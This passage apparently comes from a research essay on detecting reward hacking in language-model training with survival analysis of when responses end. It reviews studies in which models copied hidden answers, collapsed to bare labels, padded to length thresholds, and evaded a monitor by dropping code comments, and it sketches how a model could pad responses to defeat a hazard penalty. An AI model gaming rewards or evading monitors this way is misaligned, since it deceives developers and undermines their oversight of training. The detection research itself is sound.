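This is the best evidence against detecting reward hacking by length, but the curves show only mean lengths, so the two runs could have had the same termination hazards throughout or different hazards with the same mean. There is some reason to expect a small difference, because when the model's working conflicted with the hint, it sometimes added a false correction, as in the carrot puzzle, which would postpone the ending by a sentence or two. Training capped math responses at 1,024 tokens, so any very long responses would not have shown up fully.

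One planted loophole did have an obvious effect on length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning before its program, which a simple log of reasoning length would have shown. Wang, Joshi and colleagues excluded the model from the comparison because TRACE and the monitor had no reasoning to examine.

The experiments also show that a shortcut doesn't always save much work. In one variation, the hint was a calculation of up to three steps, such as $3\times3+3$ instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use harder hints, but its reward eventually came close to 1 with all of them. With the loophole for negative numbers, models often kept their reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer, which adds one character and saves almost no work.

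### When training shortens a response

A shortcut makes a short response sufficient, but training shortens responses only if the short ones earn more. Suppose that all responses still running at position $t$ have the same EOS probability $h(t)$, and let $R$ be the proxy reward. The average reward of these responses is

$$h(t)\,E[R \mid T=t] + \bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)\,E[R \mid T>t].$$

If training shifts the log-odds of EOS at this position by a small amount $\delta$, the hazard changes by $h(t)(1-h(t))\delta$. The expected reward over all responses then changes by

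$$\delta\;S(t-1)\,h(t)\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)\,\Bigl(E[R \mid T=t]-E[R \mid T>t]\Bigr).$$

Training therefore raises the hazard at positions where responses that stop earn more than those that continue, and lowers it where they earn less.

This may explain why mean length didn't reveal the hidden-answer hack. Once a model copies the answer from the prompt, its response gets full reward whether it ends at token 50 or token 500. The difference in the last bracket is then zero, so the reward favors neither a higher nor a lower hazard.

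The formula leaves out some influences on stopping. An update that changes stopping at one position usually changes it at others too. Versions of GRPO that divide by length also favor short correct answers when all correct answers earn the same reward. Still, the formula shows that less work does not imply an earlier ending unless the reward meets an extra condition, which a particular reward may not.

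### When the answer is settled

TRACE can succeed where mean length fails because it measures where the model's answer is settled, which can be far from where the text ends.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) compares two points in a response. Answer onset is where the text written so far first lets a program read off the answer. Commitment comes before that, as soon as the model favors the answer it will eventually give by a sufficient margin and no longer switches. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset. A model that learns to copy a hidden answer could commit much sooner, and have a much longer lead, without changing where its responses end.

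In ordinary reasoning, models commonly seem to commit to an answer long before they stop. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested three families of reasoning models and found that commitment usually followed a single pivotal step. The models often continued to hedge and recheck after that step, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed.

Survival analysis can treat settling as an event in its own right. Let $G$ be the position at which an answer that passes the proxy becomes settled. The settling hazard is

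$$g(t) = P(G = t \mid G \ge t,\; T \ge t),$$

the probability of settling at position $t$ among responses that are still running and not yet settled. For a simple example, suppose two checkpoints each write 100 responses, all with exactly 400 tokens of reasoning:

| Tokens of reasoning | Clean: settled | Clean: settling hazard | Hacking: settled | Hacking: settling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 5 | 0.05 | 70 | 0.70 |
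| 101–200 | 15 | 0.16 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 201–300 | 30 | 0.38 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 301–400 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Both checkpoints always end their reasoning at token 400, so for each the hazard of ending it is zero before that token and 1 at it. The settling hazard in the first band, however, is 14 times as high for the hacking checkpoint as for the other.

The TRACE score depends on both when a response's answer settles and when its reasoning ends. If the reward from a forced answer is 0 before position $G$ and 1 afterwards, the score for a response with $T$ tokens of reasoning is $1-G/T$. If each response settles at the midpoint of its band, the average score is 0.31 for the clean checkpoint and 0.75 for the hacking one. If the clean checkpoint then learned to add 400 tokens of needless checking to every response, its average score would rise to 0.66, even though its answers would settle at the same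 positions. Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognize that such overthinking could inflate the score, and suggest measuring the inflation on questions without loopholes. Estimating separate hazards for settling and ending would distinguish the two effects.

When a model counts as "settled" on an answer depends heavily on the definition. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning at every line break and recorded the first cut at which the model gave the correct answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 reached that point after an average of 29.9 steps, while its full reasoning averaged 372.5 steps. Nobody had planted a loophole, so an early correct answer is not by itself a sign of hacking.

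Models often change their answer after first getting it right. On a third of the AIME problems, Qwen3 gave the correct answer when forced to answer at some cut in its reasoning, but finished with a wrong one. In tests with image-based problems, the probability of still being correct fell to about 0.2 roughly 100 steps after the first correct answer. Forcing an answer at hundreds of cuts also gives a model that keeps changing its answer many chances to be right once.

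*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a model as committed only if its answer is correct at every later cut. By this rule, the models mostly committed near the end of their reasoning, even though they could often answer correctly from the prompt alone. The tasks and models differ from those of Caldarella and colleagues, but the choice of rule alone could shift the measured time of commitment from early to late.

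The strict rule makes the hazard of ending look too high for settled responses. A response that ends right after its first correct answer counts as settled, while one that continues has many more chances to change its answer and lose that status. The settled group therefore contains too many responses that ended soon. A multi-state model avoids this bias by letting a response move between "would pass now" and "would fail now" until it ends. An analyst can then estimate the hazard of ending from each state without using information from later in the response.

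Some responses end without ever reaching an answer that passes, which is a competing risk for settling. A response that hits the cap first is censored. The cuts also cause interval censoring, because they show only that a change happened between two checks. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured when a model became fixed on a wrong option by checking its preference after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. If the wrong option takes a lasting lead at the 50% check, the change happened between 25% and 50%. Cutting every response at the same token positions, such as every 100 tokens, makes interval censoring easy to handle, because the analyst can count settlings by band as in the table above. Cutting at percentages of each response's own length gives intervals that don't line up across responses, and these need a special estimator.

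A hack can go undetected even when the settling time is well defined. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the probability that a forced answer at step $t$ is correct from the probability, given the text so far, that the final answer will be correct. The two must agree when the reasoning ends but can differ before then. If a model always swaps in the hidden answer at the last moment, it is certain from the first token that its final answer will pass, but its forced answers may fail until the end. The model would then appear to settle as late as one that does not hack.

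### Shortcuts that shorten responses

The research-forecasting model described earlier, which ended up writing nine tokens, is the opposite of the hidden-answer case. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, the reward was 3 points for naming the better idea and −3 for the wrong one, plus or minus half a point for each of two formatting requirements. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so a nine-token response could receive the full 4 points.

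The collapse came after responses suddenly grew longer near step 24,000. The formula above may explain why. Outputs were capped at 3,600 tokens, and a response cut off before it named an idea would lose points. While responses were growing, those that stopped early would have earned more than those that continued, so training would have raised the hazard. This is a guess, since the published curves show only average length and reward.

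Mean length revealed this collapse, and a hazard would have added little once it was complete, but it might have helped while responses were still getting shorter. If responses had originally averaged about 600 tokens, a checkpoint that wrote nine tokens five times out of six and ran to the length cap the rest of the time would average 608. The mean would briefly look normal, while the hazard at token 9 would be 0.83.

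As an attempted repair, the developers trained a model on written reasoning before reinforcement learning. The model kept giving coherent explanations when the reinforcement learning used DAPO, but its explanations shrank with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO designed to remove its length bias. With Dr. GRPO, it sometimes said it preferred an idea because it was "more recent", even when the prompt contained no dates.

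Several other models have collapsed similarly, including the content-moderation model in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) ran GRPO on a single example on which bare final answers earned high reward. Mean response length fell from 510.7 tokens at step 1 to 45.7 by step 58, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy on five math benchmarks declined only later, so the paper recommends monitoring length as an early warning.

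*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that learned to write only openers such as "Thought process:", which an AI judge accepted as correct solutions. Its responses fell below 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged, neither of which happened in a normal run. In all of these collapses, the model stopped producing most of its text, so mean length was enough to detect the problem. The hidden-answer hack caused neither short responses nor a surge in KL divergence.

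### Shortcuts that lengthen responses

Verbosity learned from preference data is the best-known shortcut that lengthens responses, but a rule-based reward can also lengthen them. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model earned reward for naming the emotions shown in a video. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalized and might match the reference. The model learned to list many emotion words, and the developers added a length penalty.

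The closest thing to a published hazard comes from an experiment with a planted length loophole. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) told models to answer within a word limit but rewarded them only for exceeding it. They set the limit at the 90th percentile of each model's answer lengths before training. Control models received the same instruction and were rewarded for obeying it.

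| Model | Word limit | Answers over the limit, control | Answers over the limit, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 909 | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,472 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1,351 | 0% | 100% |

These percentages are values of the survival function, with position measured in words. For the hacking version of gpt-oss-20b, $S(909)$ is 1, so the hazard was zero, allowing for rounding, at every position up to the limit. The control model's survival function had fallen to zero by the same point.

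The result agrees with the formula, since an answer that stopped below the limit earned nothing, while one that continued could still earn the reward. Past the limit, longer answers earned no more, and a response that used all 8,192 of its tokens received −1. The hazard should therefore have risen again before the tokens ran out. Some answers were three times as long as the limit.

Mean length would have been enough here too, because every answer from the hacking models was longer than every answer from their controls. The case is also easy, since the hack was to write too much. Still, it shows the value of measuring reasoning and answers separately, because the hacking models' reasoning averaged only 120 to 160 words, much of it about staying within the limit.

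The same experiments show that one reward can affect length differently from run to run. In a coding task, Yan and Hewitt rewarded programs that passed some tests but failed others. For both gpt-oss models, some runs ended with the reasoning reduced to phrases such as "Output code", while others kept long reasoning that included a draft of the program. The runs differed only in their random seeds and had similar shares of hacks. A detector based on reasoning length could have caught the hack in one run and missed it in another.

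### Shortcuts that reshape lengths or leave them alone

The research-forecasting project also produced a shortcut that should change the shape of the length distribution. To stop responses from collapsing to nine tokens, the developers penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its label.

With such a penalty, responses that stop before 600 characters earn less reward than those that continue, and text beyond 600 characters earns nothing more. The hazard should therefore be low before that point and high just after it. A model that hasn't learned the shortcut might write explanations with the same mean length but much more variation, depending on how hard the two ideas are to compare. Comparing mean lengths would then miss the filler, but comparing hazards would show many responses ending just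 past the threshold. The published results include no length distribution for this run, so this prediction is untested.

With other shortcuts, there is no reason to expect a change in when the model stops. In a third task by Yan and Hewitt, a model divided a total score of 1 between two responses that people had rated equally good. Training rewarded it for favoring the one labeled as written by Gemini, and the hacking models did so in 93% to 100% of cases. A fair verdict of 0.5 and 0.5 has as many characters as a biased one of 0.9 and 0.1.

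A hack can be even harder to detect in a long agent run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 runs of AI research agents that contained reward hacking. The median run had 264 commands, one of which was a hack. The researchers had inserted the hacks themselves in 128 of the runs, so these figures can't show how natural hacking changes the length of a run. But one hack among hundreds of commands could easily leave the number of commands almost unchanged.

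Direct comparisons of length are rare. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, checked whether simple features of the text could explain the success of their detector, which uses the model's internal gradients. They reported the average length of hacking and non-hacking responses from the same checkpoints, for math problems with hidden answers and for multiple-choice logic questions:

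| Task and training step | Hacking: responses | Hacking: mean words | Non-hacking: responses | Non-hacking: mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 226 | 441 | 32 | 431 |
| Logic, step 10 | 201 | 410 | 47 | 394 |
| Math, step 5 | 109 | 299 | 261 | 288 |
| Math, step 10 | 69 | 282 | 325 | 292 |

The mean lengths differ by at most about 4%, and not always in the same direction. This fits the finding in TRACE that the hidden-answer hack has little effect on mean length.

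However, the groups contain different problems. In math, a response counted as a hack if the model failed once the hint was wrong, and as honest if the model answered correctly with either hint. The hacks are therefore concentrated on problems the model could not solve reliably, which usually get longer responses. If hacking shortened those responses, the two effects could cancel out. Comparing hacking and clean checkpoints on the same prompts would remove this confound. The figures are also means, so they can't show whether the hazards matched.

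Artificial examples are a poor substitute for such a comparison. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote sample responses with and without exploits. The median length was 805 words for exploits and about 1,080 for honest solutions. The researchers had set the requested lengths, using a different scale for honest solutions, so the gap may not be evidence of how a trained model behaves. They warn that a classifier could use length to tell the two kinds apart.

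The documented cases fall into four groups:

| Effect on length | Examples | Expected change in the hazard | Does the mean reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Bare labels, empty openers, code without reasoning | Higher early in the response | Yes |
| Longer | Lists of emotion words, answers over a word limit | Lower, at least up to the point where reward stops rising | Yes |
| Reshaped | Filler up to a minimum length | Lower before the minimum, higher just after it | Possibly not |
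| Little or none | An added minus sign, biased scores | None | No |

Copying a hidden answer belongs in one of the last two rows, but we can't tell which from the published mean lengths. If it belongs in the last row, the termination hazard would fail to detect the hack, just as mean length did, and only a measure of when the answer settles would help. Researchers could find out with little extra work by using the experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues. They would sample a few thousand responses to the same prompts from the hacking and clean checkpoints, record each response's length, and compare the hazards band by band.

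## Telling a shortcut from a harmless change

Even if every shortcut changed the termination hazard, inferring a shortcut from a changed hazard would require a fourth premise, that harmless changes don't produce the same pattern. Without further controls, this premise is false. A model that has learned to guess has a higher hazard early in its responses, but so does one that has learned to solve easy problems quickly. An analyst therefore has to rule out the harmless explanations, which is sometimes hard, before treating an unusual hazard as evidence of a shortcut.

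### Rival explanations and their controls

| Harmless change | Control | What the control leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Different sampling settings | Use the same settings for both checkpoints | Training can sharpen a model's probabilities, which acts like a lower temperature |
| Changed prompt mix | Use the same prompts and compare within each prompt | Habits the model learned from a new mix of training prompts |
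| Length instruction | Remove it or give it to both checkpoints | A preference for short or long answers in the reward |
| Changed chat template | Run both checkpoints under both templates and count every end token | Each checkpoint may behave oddly under an unfamiliar template |
| New style data | Train another copy on the style data alone | Effects that appear only when style data and reward are combined |
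| Greater skill | Train another copy without the loophole, and check a sample of endings | Differences in skill that the loophole itself causes |

The analyst sets the first three at test time, so they are easy to hold fixed. Sharpening is easy to overlook because it can change the chance of stopping even when the model's ranking of the tokens stays the same, as a lower temperature did in the earlier example. The analyst can see how much of a change comes from sharpening by raising the tuned checkpoint's temperature until its average uncertainty about the next token matches the reference's.

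Suppose the chat template changed, and the hazard in the first 100 tokens is 0.10 for the reference checkpoint under the old template and 0.30 for the tuned checkpoint under the new one. If the reference checkpoint's hazard rises to 0.20 under the new template, the template alone doubles the hazard, which leaves a ratio of 1.5 to explain instead of 3.

Greater skill is the hardest explanation to remove. A clean run, which repeats the training with the loophole closed, controls for most of it. The reference checkpoint then cancels out of the comparison:

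$$\frac{h_{\text{loophole}}/h_{\text{ref}}}{h_{\text{clean}}/h_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{h_{\text{loophole}}}{h_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A model that finds a loophole may stop learning the task. In the math experiments of Wang, Pham and colleagues, a model trained on clean prompts reached 48.4% true accuracy, while one trained with hidden answers in the prompts ended at 5.7%. Part of any difference in hazard between two such runs could come from this gap in skill.

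A clean run is also possible only when someone knows about the loophole, and developers who know about a loophole would normally close it. In ordinary work, the best substitute is a set of earlier runs in which audits found no hacking. These show how much the hazard usually changes during harmless training.

Some changes in length come from changes in what the model says. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A model that became more agreeable might stop earlier on such prompts. None of the controls in the table would remove this effect. Whether it is harmless depends on whether the model learned to agree because agreement earned reward.

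### A new fault behind an ordinary length

A model can also develop a serious fault while its response length looks normal. *Reward Bias Substitution* showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. The experiment used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, for a total of 12 runs.

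| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

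At $\lambda=8$, the model wrote 11% less than before training, as developers who penalize length would expect. If the hazard were constant, it would be 1.2 times that of the runs without a penalty. Developers could not tell from those figures that accuracy on open questions had fallen by 15 percentage points while the model had become more confident. Accuracy also varied between seeds, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

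The paper's explanation is that reward models score confident answers higher. A length penalty discourages hedging, so the model gains reward by sounding sure. The experiment didn't directly test whether the reward depended more on confidence under the penalty. The model may instead have learned to leave out text that had helped it recall facts. Multiple-choice accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because those answers need only a single letter. In either case, the penalty fixed the length problem but caused another that measuring length wouldn't detect. The result comes from one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

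### What fixed data cannot distinguish

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such tests can't determine whether a correction to the reward will work. The theorem covers every score that depends only on how the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and features such as length are distributed over the fixed data. The proof constructs four cases in which all these scores are identical but training has a different result in each.

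In the construction, every response has a length, a confidence and a quality, each measured on a standard scale. The true reward is quality. The proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. The cases differ only in how length is related to confidence and quality in the starting model's responses.

If these features follow a normal distribution, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ shifts the mean of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence and quality by

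$$-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence × $\beta$ | Change in quality × $\beta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
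| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof requires the fixed data to differ from the starting model's own responses. If the data come from that model, an analyst can reweight them to estimate what training will do. Reweighting works poorly when training leads to responses that the starting model would rarely write.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a hazard monitor, which uses new responses from each checkpoint, but the construction can be adapted. Suppose length's covariances with confidence and quality are 0.5 and −0.5 in one case, and −0.5 and 0.5 in another. In both cases, the average length on the standard scale is $1/\beta$ for the model trained on the original reward and 0 for the model trained on the corrected reward. The spread is also the same in both cases, so each model's length distribution is too, and so is its hazard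 at every position. Yet the correction raises quality by $0.5/\beta$ in the first case and lowers it by $0.5/\beta$ in the second.

A second theorem in the paper shows that measuring the true reward and the other features on the trained models' own responses is sufficient to separate the four results. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that the paper surveyed reported all of these measurements. The paper uses only the mean of each feature and acknowledges that this can miss changes that leave the mean the same. Hazards would reveal such changes in length, but not in confidence or quality.

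Real reward models show a similar problem in tests of a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On general instructions, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the test pooled responses to different prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure would have been the wrong one to check. A hazard comparison that pools prompts could mislead in the same way.

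### Penalizing the hazard during training

A developer who trusted the hazard monitor might add a penalty for departing from the reference checkpoint's hazard. The model could avoid the penalty and keep the shortcut. For each prompt, it could in effect sample a length from the reference's distribution, write the shortcut answer, and pad the response to that length. As long as the shortcut answer fits within that length and padding doesn't lower the proxy reward, the hazard would match the reference's at every position while the proxy reward stayed high. The penalty would also discourage a model from learning to solve problems in fewer tokens.

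Penalizing changes in EOS probability on the same text would miss a different kind of change. If the model changed only by starting with a quick guess more often, as in the earlier example, the penalty would be zero.

Penalizing a monitored signal sometimes works. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs under a prompt that allowed it to hard-code the expected outputs. The reward was $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and $\psi$ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing programs cheated. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10 and a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, 1% to 5% did.

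Weak penalties worked much less well. With $\lambda=0.5$, a program that passed using a detected shortcut still earned 0.5, while one that failed without a shortcut earned nothing. About 81% of passing programs used shortcuts, almost the same share as without a penalty.

One monitor, which judged programs by how often words and symbols appeared in them, stopped working because the model learned to evade it. After 240 steps of training against it with $\lambda=10$, its AUC on passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored honest programs higher than shortcuts. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcut programs, and 46% of passing programs in training were shortcuts. The activation monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

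By contrast, a simple classifier that used the code's structure and the literal inputs and outputs in the code held up for 240 steps, presumably because a model has to change more to fool it. A model can remove comments without lowering its reward, and it can often add or remove filler without lowering it either, so a hazard penalty seems more like the monitor that failed.

Developers should therefore keep the hazard out of the reward. Using it to choose between finished runs is safer but still selects for hacks the monitor can't detect. Suppose half of all runs contain a hack, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. If the developers discard every flagged run, about 17% of the runs they keep contain a hack. Repeating the discarded runs with new seeds wouldn't lower that percentage.

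### False alarms

Suppose a developer tests 100 checkpoints at the 5% significance level, and none of them has learned a shortcut. The tests will give five false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so false alarms may come in clusters, but the average is still five.

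Testing many bands along the response produces far more false alarms. If an alarm sounds whenever any of 20 bands differs at the 5% level, about 64 of the 100 checkpoints would trigger it by chance, again assuming the tests are independent.

Testing each checkpoint at the 0.05% level instead would keep the average at 0.05 false alarms per 100 checkpoints. A change would then have to be 3.48 standard errors from zero, rather than 1.96, to trigger an alarm. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio, the analyst would need about 2.4 times as many endings.

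One can also retest each flagged checkpoint on a second sample of responses. If all five alarms were due to chance, an average of 0.25 would remain after the second test.

These corrections account only for chance variation. Harmless training also changes the hazard, so the threshold has to be based on the changes seen in harmless runs.

If the threshold actually gives 5% false alarms, the monitor could still help choose which checkpoints to audit. Suppose 4 of 100 checkpoints contain a new hack and the monitor detects 80% of hacks. It would raise about 3.2 correct alarms and 4.8 false ones, so 40% of its alarms would be correct. Checking 30 responses from each flagged checkpoint would take about 240 checks, compared with 3,000 for all 100. The 80% figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often a hazard monitor detects hacks.

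### An experiment with planted loopholes

Paired training runs could provide that measurement. The two runs in each pair would start from the same model and use the same prompts, settings and random seed. They would differ only in that one had a planted loophole, so the design would include the controls described above.

The experiment should include loopholes that shorten responses, lengthen them, change the shape of the length distribution, and leave length unchanged. The researchers should report results separately for each kind, because an overall detection rate would depend mostly on the mix. Both runs can use identical prompts when the loophole is a flaw in the verifier. If the loophole is an answer hidden in the prompt, the researchers would need to test both runs on prompts with and without it.

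Further runs without loopholes should each include one harmless change that could also explain a shift in termination, such as new style data, a length penalty or a new chat template. Otherwise, the experiment would measure false alarms only in runs where nothing unusual happened.

The checkpoints need to be close together. In Wang, Pham and colleagues' experiments, hacks made up 92% of the relevant math responses by step 20, while in code the share reached 81% only at step 300. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would have missed the whole transition in math.

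**Threshold.** For each checkpoint, the researchers would compute the hazard ratio relative to the starting model in bands fixed in advance, and record the largest change, measured in standard errors. A run's score is the highest value recorded at any of its checkpoints. If the threshold is the second-highest score among 39 clean runs, a new clean run has a 2 in 40 chance of exceeding it, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the runs are comparable and no scores tie. The 5% is the false alarm rate per run, not per checkpoint. The researchers would then check this rate on the other clean runs.

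A check that doesn't use length, such as replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one, would label the hacks. Lead time could be the number of steps between the alarm and the point where hacks exceed half of all responses. If that happens at step 100 and the alarm sounds at step 70, the lead time is 30 steps. An alarm before any hacking has begun should count as false. Some hacking runs would end without an alarm. These are censored, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator can estimate the share of hacking runs still undetected at each step.

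For comparison, the researchers would compute mean length, the share of responses cut off, KL divergence and the TRACE score from the same checkpoints. They should set each measure's threshold from the same clean runs, since a detector with a looser threshold would otherwise appear more sensitive.

Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% with 80% power takes about 80 hacking runs if the two detectors succeed independently, and fewer if the detectors tend to succeed on the same runs. That experiment is large but feasible with small models, since Jiang and colleagues trained up to 16 policies for a single setting.

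The hazard would be worth monitoring if it detected hacks that mean length and the share of responses cut off both missed. Otherwise, developers could keep using those two statistics, which they already log. If new style data set off the alarm about as often as a loophole did, even with a carefully chosen threshold, the fourth premise would fail.

### Other detectors

Accuracy has already been measured for three detectors published in 2026, but they all need more access to the model being fine-tuned or more labeled data than a hazard model does.

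| Detector | Access | Labels | Cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination hazard | Response lengths and how each response ended | None for the total hazard | Sampling from each checkpoint | None |
| Activation monitor | Internal activations | One model trained to hack and one trained normally | Small classifiers at every token | F1 of 0.76 to 0.96 on models trained partly or wholly to hack |
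| Gradient fingerprints | Model weights | 16 checked responses from each of two groups | One gradient calculation per response | F1 of about 0.8 on logic and code |
| HACKTRACE | Internal activations and the finished code | 133,009 labeled coding attempts | 8 milliseconds per attempt | AUC of 0.997 |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks and use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The three detectors with reported figures also evaluate single responses, while the hazard describes a whole checkpoint and can't identify which responses are hacks.

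The activation monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations with a small number of active features. Simple classifiers turn these features into a probability of hacking at each token. The researchers trained the monitor on two versions of each model, one fine-tuned on reward-hacking examples and one on ordinary instructions, then tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. They treated GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the correct labels.

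In the Llama model, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in the Qwen model it rose towards the end. A low cap could therefore cut off much of the evidence in Qwen.

Wang, Pham and colleagues' gradient fingerprint method computes the change in the model's weights that would make a given response more likely. It compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers and sorts the responses into two groups. A stronger model then inspects 16 responses from each group to decide which group is hacking. The method's F1 score on logic and code tasks was about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE.

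The method works best before hacking becomes common. On math problems, F1 was 0.77 at step 5 but 0.16 at step 20, when nearly all the relevant responses were hacks and splitting them into two groups no longer made sense. Calculating gradients for five selected layers instead of all layers cut the runtime from 10.2 minutes to 2.8. The paper gives these as times per response, which seems too long for a single gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model, so they may cover a larger set of responses.

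Filtering training data with the fingerprints also helped the model recover. Wang, Pham and colleagues took a math model that had begun to hack, with a true accuracy of 30.5%, and trained it further on its own correct responses. True accuracy reached 37.1% when they selected the responses with fingerprints, 35.0% with TRACE and 32.0% at random.

HACKTRACE has the highest reported figure, but under favorable conditions. Its prompts explicitly allowed shortcuts, which occurred in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt. The detector also had many labeled examples from the same kind of task. In a different coding environment, one version that reads only activations had an AUC of 0.917, while the version that did best in the original environment fell to 0.634.

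Jiang and colleagues also found that when the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at recognizing exploit attempts in general, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Training on all attempts raised the AUCs to between 0.96 and 0.998. The ending types suggested earlier have the same weakness, because a run in which the model deletes one failing test but still fails another would count as an ordinary failure. An analyst using cause-specific hazards should therefore give failed shortcuts their own ending type, which might reveal that a model has started trying to cheat before it succeeds.

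The hazard's main advantage is that estimating it requires little access to the model. An outside auditor who can only sample from two checkpoints could estimate the hazard, but could not read activations or calculate gradients. However, that auditor could also read the responses. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used only 22 features of the finished code and tests reached an AUC of 0.985 and ran in 1.2 milliseconds. For a known kind of shortcut with enough labeled examples, such a classifier would probably be more useful than the hazard. The hazard is more promising for shortcuts that nobody has labeled yet.
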